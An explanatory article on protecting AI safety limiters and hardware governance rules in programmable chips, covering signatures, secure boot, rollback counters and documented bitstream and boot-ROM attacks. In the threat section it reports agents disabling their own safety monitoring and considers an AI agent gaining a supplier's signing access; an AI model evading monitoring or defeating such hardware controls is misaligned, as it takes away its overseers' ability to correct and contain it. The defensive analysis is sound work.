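# Protecting AI Safety Controls and Governance Rules in Programmable Hardware from Tampering

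## Safety limits and usage rules built into programmable chips

Engineers sometimes put a limit on an AI system into a separate chip, outside the computer that runs the AI. The chip can cap a robot's speed, check that a data-centre processor has a valid licence, or count the computation the processor has done. It is often programmable, meaning that someone can change its function after manufacture by loading a new file. This lets its makers repair or revise the limit, but an attacker can also try to change it. Most methods for preventing unauthorised changes come from hardware security, the study of attacks on chips and defences against them.

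Suppose a factory uses an AI planner to control a robot arm. The planner is a neural network on an ordinary Linux computer that turns instructions such as "put the casting on the pallet" into a stream of motor commands. The commands go through an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose logic circuits are defined by a configuration file loaded onto it. The FPGA compares the speed in each command with a stored limit of 250 millimetres a second and blocks any command that exceeds it. No other wire connects the computer to the motors. The firm that designed this limiter can change the limit or fix a flaw in the circuit by sending an update, which the chip accepts only if it carries the firm's digital signature.

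### Why the limit sits outside the AI's software

A speed limit can be enforced in software, without a dedicated chip. *ROSClaw* (2026), a framework that lets AI agents operate robots, intercepts every command from the agent, rejects those above a set speed and prompts the agent to plan again. It also restricts the agent to a list of permitted interfaces, because an agent could bypass a check on speed commands alone by moving the robot through another channel or changing a parameter.

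A software safety check is exposed to faults and attacks in the software it runs alongside. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, point out that neural networks usually run on large frameworks such as PyTorch, with many third-party libraries, under a full operating system. This code was not written to safety-engineering standards, and an attacker can target any part of it. Its timing is also unpredictable because it was designed for average speed, while a safety function needs a guaranteed worst-case time. Nesti and colleagues therefore split one chip into two isolated domains. The neural network runs in one, and a monitor and a simple backup controller run in the other. The backup controller takes over when the machine leaves a safe envelope, which can include a maximum speed. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover,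 the fallback caught the network's failures. However, the two domains are kept apart by a thin software layer called a hypervisor, so the scheme's safety depends on that layer being reliable.

Training the AI to behave well does not remove the need for safety limits in hardware. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven robots, notes that the usual safety training for language models concerns text, so a harmless-sounding instruction can still produce a dangerous movement. It calls for hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands as they arrive. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), an operating system for AI-driven robots, already treats the robot's joint limits and hardware emergency stops as the innermost and most authoritative layer of safety, above its software checks.

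Moving the check into hardware helps only if commands cannot bypass it. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) sets a general condition that every proposal that could move the robot must pass the safety layer before it reaches the motors. The layer must also be separate enough from the planner that others can audit it on its own.

The closest existing system to the robot limiter protects an AI accelerator, a chip or circuit that speeds up neural-network arithmetic. Normally, software starts an accelerator by writing addresses and sizes into its registers one at a time and then setting a start bit, and the accelerator runs with whatever values the registers hold. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) puts a gate made of FPGA logic on the only path to those registers. A separate board approves each job by encrypting the full list of twelve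 register writes, with a sequence number, under a key that the software does not have. The gate verifies the whole list and marks the approval as used before writing any registers itself. In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs, blocked all 14,700 altered or repeated ones, and added about ten microseconds per job.

El-Hadedy also proved, for every possible input, that the gate's release path behaves as designed. The proof helps only while that circuit is the one in the chip. El-Hadedy states that the design assumes untrusted software cannot reset or reconfigure the FPGA, and that physical attacks are out of scope. The robot limiter depends on the same assumption. With the check in its own chip, the factory no longer has to rely on the planner to limit the robot's speed, but it must trust that the chip still contains the limiter.

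### Why the chip is programmable

A fixed chip would remove much of this worry, because an attacker could not load anything into it, but limits sometimes have to change. The factory may fit a heavier gripper, a regulator may lower the permitted speed, or someone may find a mistake in the comparison circuit. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for licence checks inside AI chips, estimates that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and that new accelerators take even longer to displace the old ones. Engineers can update programmable logic in the time it takes to send a file. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) therefore argues for embedding a block of FPGA logic in an otherwise fixed chip, so that engineers can patch a security hole after deployment, or route signals around a compromised component, without redesigning the whole chip.

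*Research on the Security of SRAM-Based FPGAs* (2025), a review, notes that the most common kind of FPGA keeps its configuration interfaces open after start-up so that engineers can reload or read back the design, and that attackers have used those interfaces too. Manufacturers offer locks against this. In *Eric Sivertson discusses FPGAs and robot security*, Oitzman (2026) interviewed Sivertson, a vice-president of the FPGA maker Lattice, whose devices store two copies of the configuration on the chip, let the buyer lock them, and use a known-good copy to supervise updates to the other. Sivertson has a commercial interest in these features, but the interview also warns that safety limits give little protection if an attacker can alter the data they work from, which applies to any brand. A designer could fix the comparison circuit in silicon and leave only the limit of 250 changeable, but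 that number would then need as much protection as the circuit did.

### Bitstreams, hashes, signatures and fuses

A file called a bitstream configures an FPGA. The most common FPGAs hold their configuration in memory that loses its contents without power, so they reload the bitstream at every start, typically from a separate memory chip on the same board. While the robot is switched off, the limiter exists only as a file, so anyone who can replace the file can replace the limiter. Microcontrollers and AI accelerators similarly depend on firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's basic functions.

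A device can detect a changed file by using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit digest. Changing the limit from 250 to 251 yields a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same digest as the first. Simpler checksums, such as the cyclic redundancy check, are designed to catch accidental errors, and a forger can make an altered file with the same checksum as the original.

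A digest stored beside the file does not stop an attacker who replaces both. A digital signature does, because making one takes a secret. The firm has a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it puts in the chip. Writing *m* for the bitstream and *H*(*m*) for its digest, the firm computes

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

and sends *m* and *s* together. The chip works out *H*(*m*) for itself and accepts the file only if Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*) succeeds. A thief who reads everything in the chip learns how to check signatures and still cannot make one. WADJET's gate lacks this advantage, since it shares one secret key with the board that approves jobs, so anyone who extracted the key from the gate could forge approvals.

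The public key also needs protection, because an attacker who replaces it with their own can produce signatures that the chip will accept. Designers therefore store it in one-time-programmable memory, a bank of on-chip fuses or antifuses that can each be changed only once. To save space, they often store only a digest of the key, and the chip checks the digest of any key it receives against the stored one.

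### What integrity covers

Integrity means that code, configuration and state have not changed without authorisation. In the limiter, the code is the comparison circuit, the configuration is the number 250, and the state includes the record that somebody has pressed the emergency stop. All three matter because an attacker could defeat the limiter by altering the stored number, without touching the circuit.

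*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a standard reference for these terms, defines data integrity in much the same way but also includes accidental change. Its narrow definition covers only whether values have stayed constant, not whether they are right or whether their source deserves trust. Several related properties are often mistaken for integrity, and the limiter can lose each of them in a different way.

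| Property | What it requires | A failure of the robot limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the code, configuration or state without authorisation | Someone overwrites the stored limit in the running chip with 2,000 mm/s |
| Authenticity | The update comes from the firm entitled to issue it | The chip checks only that a file arrived undamaged, and installs a stranger's limiter |
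| Freshness | The version is the current one | After an injury the firm cut the limit from 500 to 250; someone reinstalls the older file, whose signature is still valid |
| Confidentiality | Only authorised people can read the design | A competitor copies the bitstream, while the arm goes on obeying its limit |
| Availability | The function works when people need it | An intruder spoils the stored file, the chip cannot start, and the arm stands still |
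| Correctness | The function does what its authors meant | An engineer types 2,500 for 250, the firm signs the file, and the chip applies it exactly |

The properties depend on one another. Shirey notes that nobody can confirm where data came from if it has changed on the way, so authenticity requires integrity. Confidentiality matters for security as well as for commercial reasons when the file contains a secret key.

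Keeping a device available can conflict with the other security goals. A device that detects tampering can usually only refuse to run, which is normally the safe outcome for a robot arm on a factory floor. Sivertson's counterexample is a car on the road, where an attacker can cause harm just by keeping a processor from starting. A designer therefore has to decide in advance what the machine does when its limiter stops working. Even a correct limiter only does what its designers intended, and that intention may have been poor.

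### Who wants the rule to hold

The robot limiter is a safety control, a function that keeps a machine's behaviour within a limit or stops the machine. The factory's owner usually wants the limiter to work because the people beside the arm are the owner's employees and the owner is responsible for their injuries.

Governance logic applies rules about how a chip may be used, often set by someone other than its owner. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, catalogues twenty mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. One proposal gives a chip a usage allowance that shrinks with each authorised computation. Others add embedded off-switches or a separate "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip from alongside it. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator already counts its arithmetic operations, but the counters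 are meant for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a rule that someone wants to break.

People outside the data centre rely on such rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names them as regulators, auditors and the other parties to international agreements. Whoever holds the licence-signing key that the chip trusts has power over the rule, and *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) identifies that holder as the governance authority.

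An owner who must buy a licence, or who may not train a model above a certain size, gains by defeating the mechanism. The circuit may be nearly the same as the robot limiter, and the signature check identical. But a design that is adequate in the factory may be useless against this owner, who has the chip on a bench, controls its power supply, and can destroy several chips while learning how to break into one.

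Safety limits and usage rules are not completely distinct, because a factory behind on its orders may also want a robot arm to move faster than its safety limit permits. European law takes this into account. Annex III of the EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex) requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption", and requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. It also forbids changes to settings or rules, whether by operators or by the machine itself as it learns, where these could create a hazard. The regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Manufacturers' associations had asked to delay the corruption clause until 11 December 2027. They estimated that compliance would cost more than a million euros per platform, while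 European trade unions opposed any delay, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*.

### Who might attack

Ansari sorts adversaries by their resources, from commercial firms up to states, but knowing what access the attacker has is more useful for judging a particular defence.

A remote intruder may take over the planning computer or the update server through the network. The intruder can then send the limiter any command or file but cannot touch the board. Signatures and a single path to the motors are strong defences against such an intruder, provided that the checking circuit has no flaw and the private key stays secret.

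Interference between users of the same chip is a much bigger risk in cloud computing than in a robot arm. A cloud provider may let several customers use one FPGA or accelerator, where they share its wiring and power supply. The 2025 review of FPGA security cites an experiment in which logic on one part of a chip lowered the voltage enough to affect a processor on another part, so a software barrier does not fully separate customers.

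An owner who has the device can open the case, attach instruments and replace the memory chip that stores the bitstream. A thief or a bribed technician has the same access for a shorter time. A signature check is still necessary against these people, but they can also attack the circuit that performs it.

Makers and their suppliers can tamper with a chip before anyone else can. An FPGA design commonly includes blocks bought from other companies, and commercial design software converts it all into a bitstream. The same review describes malicious circuits inserted through both the purchased blocks and the software. It adds that few researchers count the FPGA manufacturer among the possible attackers, because everyone trusts it by default. A supplier who holds the signing key can sign a malicious bitstream without breaking the signature protection.

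The last threat is the AI system itself. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an ABC News story from October, relays OpenAI's report that agents running on its models had weakened the company's own safety monitoring. An AI planner is in much the same position as a remote intruder, except that it is authorized to send commands. El-Hadedy designed WADJET for this case, in which untrusted software regularly operates the accelerator and the gate must check whether someone approved the particular job. The robot's planner cannot sign an update, so it cannot raise its own limit that way. But if the factory's supplier lets a similar agent write the limiter's code or run the signing server, that agent has a supplier's access, and its work will carry a genuine signature.

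## How a device checks its code before starting

A signature on the limiter's file has no effect until some part of the chip checks it, and an attacker who could change that part could make it accept any file. Adding a second checker to verify the first doesn't solve this, because the attacker could change the second one instead. The sequence of checks therefore has to start with something that nothing else on the device checks, called the root of trust. In most chips, this is the boot ROM (read-only memory), a short program that the manufacturer builds permanently into the silicon, together with the fuses that hold the digest of the firm's public key.

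Secure boot starts a device by extending trust outwards from this root. The boot ROM checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software does the same for the piece after it, and so on until the operating system and the limiter are running. If any check fails, the start-up stops.

### Refusing code and recording it

Some devices record what they load without refusing any of it, which engineers call measured boot. Before a stage *m* runs, the stage before it computes the digest *H*(*m*) and folds it into a protected register *r*:

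*r*(new) = *H*(*r*(old) ‖ *H*(*m*))

The symbol ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it directly or, in practice, make the hash produce a chosen value. A malicious program therefore cannot make the register look as if the genuine program had loaded, but it can still run. A robot arm with only measured boot would start with an unauthorised limiter and accurately record that it had loaded.

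Measured boot, which records the code a device loads, is useful when someone else will decide whether to trust the device, such as a regulator checking an accelerator's firmware over a network. The people beside the robot arm need secure boot, which stops the chip from loading code that fails its check. The company behind the limiter can use both on one device, so that its engineers can also see remotely which version is running.

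### Start-up on a chip with processors and programmable logic

Suppose the firm builds the limiter on a Zynq UltraScale+, a Xilinx (now AMD) chip that combines ordinary processors with FPGA logic. It was the most common choice in the satellite AI projects that *AegisSat* (Li, Novruzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed. In the robot, the FPGA logic would perform the speed comparison, and the processors would handle updates and diagnostics.

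Ravi, Jati and Bhasin (2023), in *Breaking RSA Authentication on Zynq-7000 SoC and Beyond*, describe the start-up of an older chip in the family. The UltraScale+ uses newer cryptography but follows the same broad order:

1. At power-on the boot ROM runs and begins reading the boot image, a package of all the other files, from a flash chip or memory card outside the device.
2. The boot ROM takes the public key from the image, computes its digest and compares it with the digest in the fuses. If they differ, start-up ends.
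3. The boot ROM uses that key to authenticate the first-stage loader, a small program that will load everything else. It then runs the loader.
4. The loader verifies the partition table, which lists the remaining parts of the image, where each belongs, and whether each has a signature.
5. The loader takes each part in turn, verifies its signature, decrypts it if necessary and puts it in place. Software goes into memory. The bitstream goes into the FPGA logic, and from then on the limiter exists as a circuit.
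6. The loader hands over to the operating system, or to another loader that has to check the operating system in the same way.

The firm uses two levels of key. The primary key, whose digest is in the fuses, signs only secondary keys, which sign the software and the bitstream. The firm can therefore keep the primary private key locked away and use it rarely, which matters because nobody can change the digest in the fuses once it is written.

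Ravi and colleagues point out that on the Zynq-7000, the fuse that makes signatures compulsory forces the boot ROM to authenticate only the first-stage loader. The partition table determines whether the loader checks anything else, so a firm could sign the loader, leave the limiter's bitstream unsigned, and still have a device with secure boot switched on.

### What encryption adds

The image may also be encrypted, usually with AES, a standard cipher that uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Encryption keeps competitors from copying the design, but it does not by itself prevent changes. In a common way of using AES, cipher-block chaining, the chip recovers each block of the original from two blocks of the encrypted file:

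*P*(*i*) = *D*(*C*(*i*)) ⊕ *C*(*i* − 1)

Here *C* is the encrypted file, *D* is decryption with the secret key, and ⊕ flips the bits of one value wherever the other has a 1. Someone who doesn't know the key can flip a bit in the decrypted block *P*(*i*) by flipping the same bit in *C*(*i* − 1), but this also scrambles the previous decrypted block, *P*(*i* − 1).

Designers therefore add an authentication tag, a short value that only a holder of a secret key can compute. The newer AES-GCM mode produces this tag along with the encrypted data. As in WADJET's gate, the chip must hold the secret. If a firm uses one key in all its products for convenience, anyone who extracts it from one device can compromise them all. A physical unclonable function, which Xilinx (2022) lists among the Zynq UltraScale+'s features, partly addresses this problem. This circuit derives a value from tiny manufacturing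 differences, and designers can use it to protect a different key in each device.

The Zynq UltraScale+ also has an "encrypt only" mode, which relies on the shared key and omits signatures. Researchers at the security company F-Secure found that in this mode the boot ROM does not authenticate the boot header, which includes the address where the first program starts. An attacker could change this address to run their own code. The researchers found a similar flaw in how the first-stage loader read the partition table. According to Cyware, Xilinx could patch the loader, but fixing the boot ROM required new silicon. Customers can avoid both problems by using the mode with signatures, which Xilinx had already recommended.

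A buyer who does not want signatures still has to secure the device's fuses. AMD's *Design Advisory for Versal ACAP, Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC/RFSoC and UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Devices* warns that an attacker could program unused fuses to make the device run the attacker's code or reject the owner's, a result AMD compares to ransomware.

### The argument for secure boot

The case for secure boot rests on four premises:

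1. The first code to run is correct, and nobody can replace it.
2. The signature check is sound, so nobody can make a file that passes it without the private key.
3. Each stage checks everything it loads before using any of it.
4. Only the right party can sign.

If all four premises hold, the right party approved everything that is running when start-up ends. The proof starts with the boot ROM, which is good by the first premise. A good stage loads only files with valid signatures, and by the second and fourth premises those files came from the right party, so the next stage is good too. A failure at any stage undermines every later one, because an attacker who controls a stage can switch off the checks it should have made.

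The conclusion does not rule out an old file with a known flaw, which also has a valid signature, so the device needs a version counter to reject it. The argument also depends on the chip computing correctly, and an attacker with the right equipment can disturb its power supply during the check. Anyone who steals the signing key defeats the fourth premise without touching the device. The other three premises have all failed in commercial products.

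### When the first code is wrong

On 18 June 2026, researchers at the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an attack on the boot ROM of Apple's A12 and A13 chips, which Apple first used in iPhones in 2018 and 2019. The attacker must have the phone in hand, put it into a recovery mode and connect it to a small microcontroller board. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack then takes less than two seconds and finishes before any of Apple's signed software loads.

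In recovery mode the boot ROM accepts data over USB. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* explains that the USB controller could write incoming data to the wrong place in memory, overwriting memory that the boot code was using. Another circuit in the chip restricts which memory the controller can reach, but the boot ROM had set it up wrongly, and the attack required both mistakes. The A14 and later chips appear to configure the restriction correctly, which prevents the attack. The older A11 is not affected because its USB software resets the write position after each packet.

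The A13 also has a defence called pointer authentication, which detects changes to some of the addresses that determine what code runs next. The researchers needed extra steps to get around it, but they succeeded. The attack does not directly compromise the Secure Enclave, a separate processor in the same chip that protects keys and passcodes, so separating the most sensitive functions from the main boot chain limited the damage.

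Apple cannot repair the affected chips, because no update can change the boot ROM. In practice, a phone is at risk mostly when it is stolen, seized or left unattended for a few minutes, whereas the owner of an AI accelerator with a similar flaw would always have physical access to the chip.

### When an attacker can replace the first code

Cisco's Trust Anchor had the opposite problem, because its first code was too easy to change. Cisco introduced this security module in 2013 and used it in many routers, switches and firewalls. *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor*, by Kataria, Housley and colleagues, examined a router in which the module was an FPGA that checked the main processor's start-up software. If the check failed, the FPGA reset the processor after about 100 seconds.

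The FPGA was the root of trust, but it loaded its own bitstream from an ordinary flash chip and could not authenticate it. The router's operating system included a bitstream update tool that did not check signatures either. An attacker with full administrative control of the router could therefore rewrite the component meant to detect such an attacker, and the change would survive a restart.

Kataria and colleagues worked out only how the bitstream configures the FPGA's few hundred pins. They could therefore avoid decoding the chip's logic, which would have involved tens of thousands of cells in an undocumented format. They changed 15 bytes to disconnect the signal that reset the processor, and another 154 bits to correct the bitstream's cyclic redundancy checks. The FPGA could still detect inauthentic software, but it could no longer reset the processor in response.

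CERT-EU's *Thrangrycat* (2019) explains that the attack worked remotely when combined with a flaw in the router's web interface, which could give an attacker the access needed to reach the FPGA. Cisco (2019) promised software updates and warned that an attack could leave the device unusable until someone replaced the hardware. Updates could close the known routes to the flash chip, but the FPGA would still accept whatever the flash chip held. Kataria and colleagues concluded that properly repairing the equipment, which often stays in service for ten or twenty years, required new hardware.

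This case is the closest to the robot limiter because both use an FPGA for a safety function and connect it to the outside world through a few pins. If the limiter's FPGA could not authenticate its bitstream, the limiter would be open to the same attack, however carefully the firm designed the comparison circuit.

### When the signature check is unsound

AMD's processors contain microcode, low-level code that determines how they carry out instructions, and AMD issues signed patches to correct it. In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD that they could forge those patches. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their explanation.

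The flaw was in the digest rather than in RSA, the well-established signature scheme that the check used. AMD had computed the digest with CMAC, a method for computing authentication tags with a secret key, instead of a hash function. Anyone who has the key can calculate a correction that gives a different message the same tag. Every processor had to contain the key to check patches, so extracting it from one would expose every other processor with the same key.

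The researchers found the key on an old processor. It was an example key that NIST, the US standards agency, had already published, and AMD had kept using it through several processor generations. With it, the researchers could forge public keys with the same digest as AMD's real one, and patches with the same digest as a patch AMD had signed.

An attacker needs administrator rights on the machine to exploit the flaw. An administrator already controls most of a computer, but AMD's SEV-SNP protection is meant to keep a cloud customer's data safe even from the people who run the server. Those people have administrator rights, so they could use malicious microcode to defeat it.

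AMD could repair this flaw even though it was in permanent code. In December 2024, it gave customers a fix that replaced the weak digest with a secure hash function. A separate security processor installs the new check early in start-up, before the main processor can load a forged patch. SEV-SNP customers can confirm from a signed report that their server has the fix. AMD added its newest generation, Zen 5, to the list of affected processors in April 2025. In June, *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), from the server maker MiTAC, repeated AMD's statement that nobody had reported a real attack. Machines without the update remain vulnerable, and researchers have used them to study how the processors work, as in Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen*.

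Design software can also weaken a check whose circuit is sound. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale 3D ICs and UltraScale+ 3D ICs* (2024) reports that Vivado, the company's FPGA design tool, sometimes produced encrypted bitstreams with insecure settings. An adversary with one such bitstream could forge others that any device with the same key would accept. A customer who had enabled every protection on the chip could therefore still have made forgery possible by publishing one of these bitstreams as an update.

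### When the chip uses data before checking it

In April 2020 researchers in Bochum disclosed Starbleed, an attack on Xilinx's older Virtex-6 FPGAs and its 7-Series, which brought in about 35 per cent of the company's revenue at the time. These chips decrypted a bitstream with AES and verified an authentication tag at the end of it. Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020) found in *The Unpatchable Silicon* that the chips carried out commands from the bitstream before checking the tag.

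They used the weakness of cipher-block chaining to alter one of those commands, so that the chip put 32 bits of the decrypted design in a register anyone could read. At the end of the file the chip detected the bad tag and reset itself, as designed. But the reset did not clear that register, because the chip normally uses it after a restart to determine which bitstream to load. Each attempt took 7.9 milliseconds. Recovering the whole design of a mid-sized chip took 3 hours and 42 minutes, and they estimated about 26 hours for the largest.

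The attack made it possible to forge bitstreams as well as read the design. A chip that decrypts anything on request can also be used, with some extra steps, to produce validly encrypted files. The authentication tag should have prevented this, but the key for computing it was inside the encrypted file, so anyone who broke the encryption could choose that key and compute a valid tag.

Earlier attacks on the same chips required laboratory instruments to measure their power use or probe the silicon with light, but Starbleed required only the encrypted file and a connection to the chip's configuration port. The researchers tested it on development boards, but they noted that in some products a networked microcontroller operates this port, which might allow a remote attack. Xilinx confirmed the flaw the day after the researchers reported it and agreed that it could not be patched. Ruhr-Universität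 Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) states that the only way to remove the flaw is to replace the chip.

Xilinx had already changed the design in its next generation, UltraScale and UltraScale+. According to *A Cautionary Note on Protecting Xilinx UltraScale Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine* (2022), these chips have AES-GCM, RSA signatures and an additional checksum every eight 32-bit words in the file, so they detect tampering much sooner. Customers can also set a fuse that makes the chip accept only files with an RSA signature. The chip then verifies the signature before decrypting anything, which stops Starbleed.

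### When an attacker can skip the check

The RSA protection in the new generation also had a flaw. An FPGA does not have enough spare memory to hold a whole design while it checks the signature, so the UltraScale+ writes the design directly into the logic cells where it will later run. A command near the end of the file then starts the check, but the signature does not cover that command. Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) found in *JustSTART* that replacing this command with the ordinary start command would make the chip run the design without checking it.

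The researchers found the flaw by fuzzing, which means sending a device large numbers of slightly altered inputs and watching for unexpected behaviour. Xilinx does not publish the internal design of the configuration circuit, so they had only the chips and scattered documents to work from. In 17 hours, one of their programs tried 32,768 variations of a file with an invalid signature, and two of those variations started the chip.

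The attacker must be able to change the stored bitstream or load one through a configuration port. The circuit cannot be patched, but AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) describes how to block the attack by setting another fuse so that the chip accepts only encrypted files. This works because the command that starts the signature check also starts decryption. If an attacker leaves out that command, the design stays encrypted and does nothing useful. For this reason, AMD says that customers who do not mind others reading their design need not take special care of the encryption key.

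Few customers would have guessed that authentication needed encryption to work. Ender, Hahn and colleagues note that Xilinx's documents discussed signing bitstreams without encrypting them, and that US Department of Defense guidance recommended authentication alone to protect against someone swapping the file. Their fuzzing also showed that Starbleed's basic flaw persists in the newer chips when signatures are not compulsory, although frequent checksums make it much harder to exploit. A customer therefore has to set both fuses to be safe from both attacks. The researchers demonstrated JustSTART on stand-alone FPGAs and say that chips with built-in processors, such as the Zynq, need a different testing method.

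A device can also verify one copy of the data and use another. Ravi and colleagues found that the Zynq-7000's first-stage loader read the partition table from the memory card, then read it again with its signature. It verified the second copy but used the first. A device imitating a memory card could supply a false table on the first reading and the genuine one on the second, causing the chip to run an unsigned program. In their demonstration, the researchers switched between two real cards by hand, adding a delay to the loader to give themselves time.

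Xilinx published a corrected loader 17 days after the flaw was reported. It could do so because the loader is ordinary software and not part of the boot ROM. But the faulty loader still carries a valid signature, so devices without a version counter would still accept it.

### How much to make permanent

The lessons of these cases seem contradictory. Apple and Xilinx could not repair code that was fixed in silicon, while Cisco's root of trust failed because anyone who controlled the router could rewrite it. Ender, Moradi and Paar note the irony that a reconfigurable chip's security functions are not reconfigurable.

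They favour a compromise that another group built on the Zynq-7000. The permanent part of the chip only verifies a signature on a small first bitstream. That bitstream contains the decryption circuit, which then loads the real design. If someone finds a flaw in the decryption circuit, the manufacturer can sign and distribute a better one. A flaw in the signature check would still be permanent, but the check has less code, so there is less room for mistakes and it can be tested more thoroughly.

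Better testing might have caught some of these flaws before manufacture. Xilinx's public documentation described both the encryption scheme and the register that Starbleed exploited, so Ender, Moradi and Paar think that a formal model of the chip could have exposed the problem. An engineer would write a rule, such as "decrypted data must never reach a readable register," and a program would search for violations. However, someone must think of the right rule and describe the design accurately, and the methods scale poorly to large circuits. The three researchers also recommend open designs such as OpenTitan, a root of trust that anyone can inspect. Neither approach guarantees a correct boot ROM, but a buyer has more reason to trust one that outsiders have tried to break.

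### Which of the limiter's files need a signature

The speed limit holds even if the planner's software is unsigned, because the limiter treats every command as untrusted. But everything that can alter the limiter needs a signature, including several files that a designer might overlook.

| File | What an attacker could do if it had no signature |
|---|---|
| First-stage loader | Turn off all the later checks |
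| Boot header and partition table | Start a different program, or list the bitstream as needing no signature |
| Limiter bitstream | Install a circuit that lets every command through |
| Speed-limit file | Replace 250 with 2,000 |
| Calibration file | Make the limiter miscalculate the arm's speed |
| Operating system on the limiter's own processors | Change the limit or reload the logic after start-up |
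| Recovery image, the known-good copy that loads after a failed update | Install a false limiter there, then cause an update to fail |

The firm may well keep the speed limit in a separate file so that engineers can adjust it without rebuilding the circuit. If the limiter's software reads that file after the operating system has started, neither the boot ROM nor the first-stage loader will check it. To protect the limit, the firm can put it inside the signed bitstream, list the file in the partition table as a signed part, or write its own check into the limiter. The signature should also cover the robot model and the unit of measurement. Otherwise someone could take a limit of 1,500 signed for a fenced-off machine and install it on an arm that works beside people.

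Tampering with calibration data can also defeat a speed limiter. Suppose the planner's commands give speed in motor steps per second, and a stored factor converts steps to millimetres. If someone reduces that factor to an eighth of its true value, the limiter will calculate 250 millimetres a second for a command that would move the arm at 2,000. It will approve the command even though its comparison circuit and limit are unchanged.

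The firm cannot sign some of the limiter's data, such as the record that somebody has pressed the emergency stop, because that data changes while the robot works. The same is true of the usage counter in an AI accelerator. The chip has to protect such data itself.

The firm must also decide what the motors do while the chip is checking its files and after it has rejected one. Cisco's router ran by default and stopped only if the FPGA sent a reset signal, so an attacker could keep it running by blocking the signal on one pin. The robot's motor drive should instead move the arm only while it receives a continuous signal from the limiter, so that the arm stays still when the chip rejects its bitstream and sends no signal.

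## Old but validly signed versions: rollback attacks and version counters

Suppose version 7 of the robot limiter has a flaw. It compares each commanded speed with 250, but a command to move backwards carries a minus sign. Since −2,000 is less than 250, the limiter lets the arm swing backwards at full speed. The firm corrects the comparison, signs version 8 and sends it to the factory. Anyone who kept a copy of version 7 can still reinstall it, and secure boot will accept it because the firm signed it. In a rollback attack, someone loads an old, validly signed version to bring back a flaw or a repealed rule.

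A signature shows that the firm once approved a file. According to Intel's *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices* (2025), a successful check establishes that a bitstream comes from the device's owner and that nobody has changed it since its creation. The owner may no longer approve of the file, but it cannot withdraw the signature from copies that other people hold. The firm could cancel the key that signed version 7, but the chip would then also reject every good file signed with that key. *Ratcheting*, in NVIDIA's documentation for its automotive computers, describes a version check added to secure boot because obsolete programs still have valid credentials.

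Rules for AI can have the same gap. *Governable AI* (2025), which proposes a separate module to enforce rules on an AI system, lists ten steps for signing and loading those rules. A rule that the signers had since repealed would still pass all ten steps, so a device that used them would also need a version check.

### Two meanings of "rollback"

Engineers also use "rollback" for a legitimate repair. Li and colleagues list "robust rollback capabilities" among the strengths of their satellite design, meaning that a satellite returns to a known-good recovery image when an update fails. They also list rollback attacks among the threats the design must stop.

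A device may load an older version during recovery or in a rollback attack. The maker still approves the version used in recovery but has withdrawn the one an attacker picks. The chip cannot judge motives, so it needs a rule for telling approved old versions from withdrawn ones.

### How a version counter works

The usual rule is a minimum version number. The firm writes a number *v* into each file, inside the part that the signature covers, so that nobody can relabel version 7 as version 9. The chip keeps a minimum *m* in one-time-programmable memory, where it can rise but never fall. At start-up the chip loads a file only if

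the signature is valid and *v* ≥ *m*

and once a newer version has started successfully, the chip raises *m* to *v*.

NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes this scheme on the Jetson Orin, a family of small computers for robots and other machines. If the software's number equals the number in the fuses, the computer loads it. If the software's number is higher, the computer loads it and burns fuses until the stored number matches. If the software's number is lower, start-up stops.

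The chip should burn the fuse last. A safe order for the limiter would be:

1. The chip writes version 8 into a spare slot in its flash memory and leaves version 7 where it is.
2. It restarts, checks the signature on version 8 and confirms that 8 is not below the stored minimum of 7.
3. Version 8 starts and tests itself, for instance by confirming that it blocks excessive speed in both directions.
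4. The chip copies version 8 over version 7, so that both slots hold the repaired limiter.
5. It burns a fuse, which raises the minimum to 8.

From then on, this chip will not run version 7. Without a counter, anyone who could write to the flash memory could reinstall version 7 at any time, and the chip would run it.

Raising the counter too early can leave the chip with no version it can run. Suppose the chip burned the fuse as soon as version 8 arrived, but version 8 failed to start on this model of board. The chip would reject version 7 as too old and could not run version 8. The arm would stand still until the firm signed a working version 9 and an engineer loaded it. On a satellite, which no engineer can visit, the same mistake could end the mission.

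With the safe order, the limiter survives a power failure at any point:

| When the power fails | What happens at the next start |
|---|---|
| Step 1, writing version 8 | The half-written file fails its signature check, and the chip starts version 7 |
| Steps 2 and 3, starting and testing | The chip tries version 8 again and can still return to version 7 |
| Step 4, copying | One slot holds a damaged file, and the chip starts version 8 from the other |
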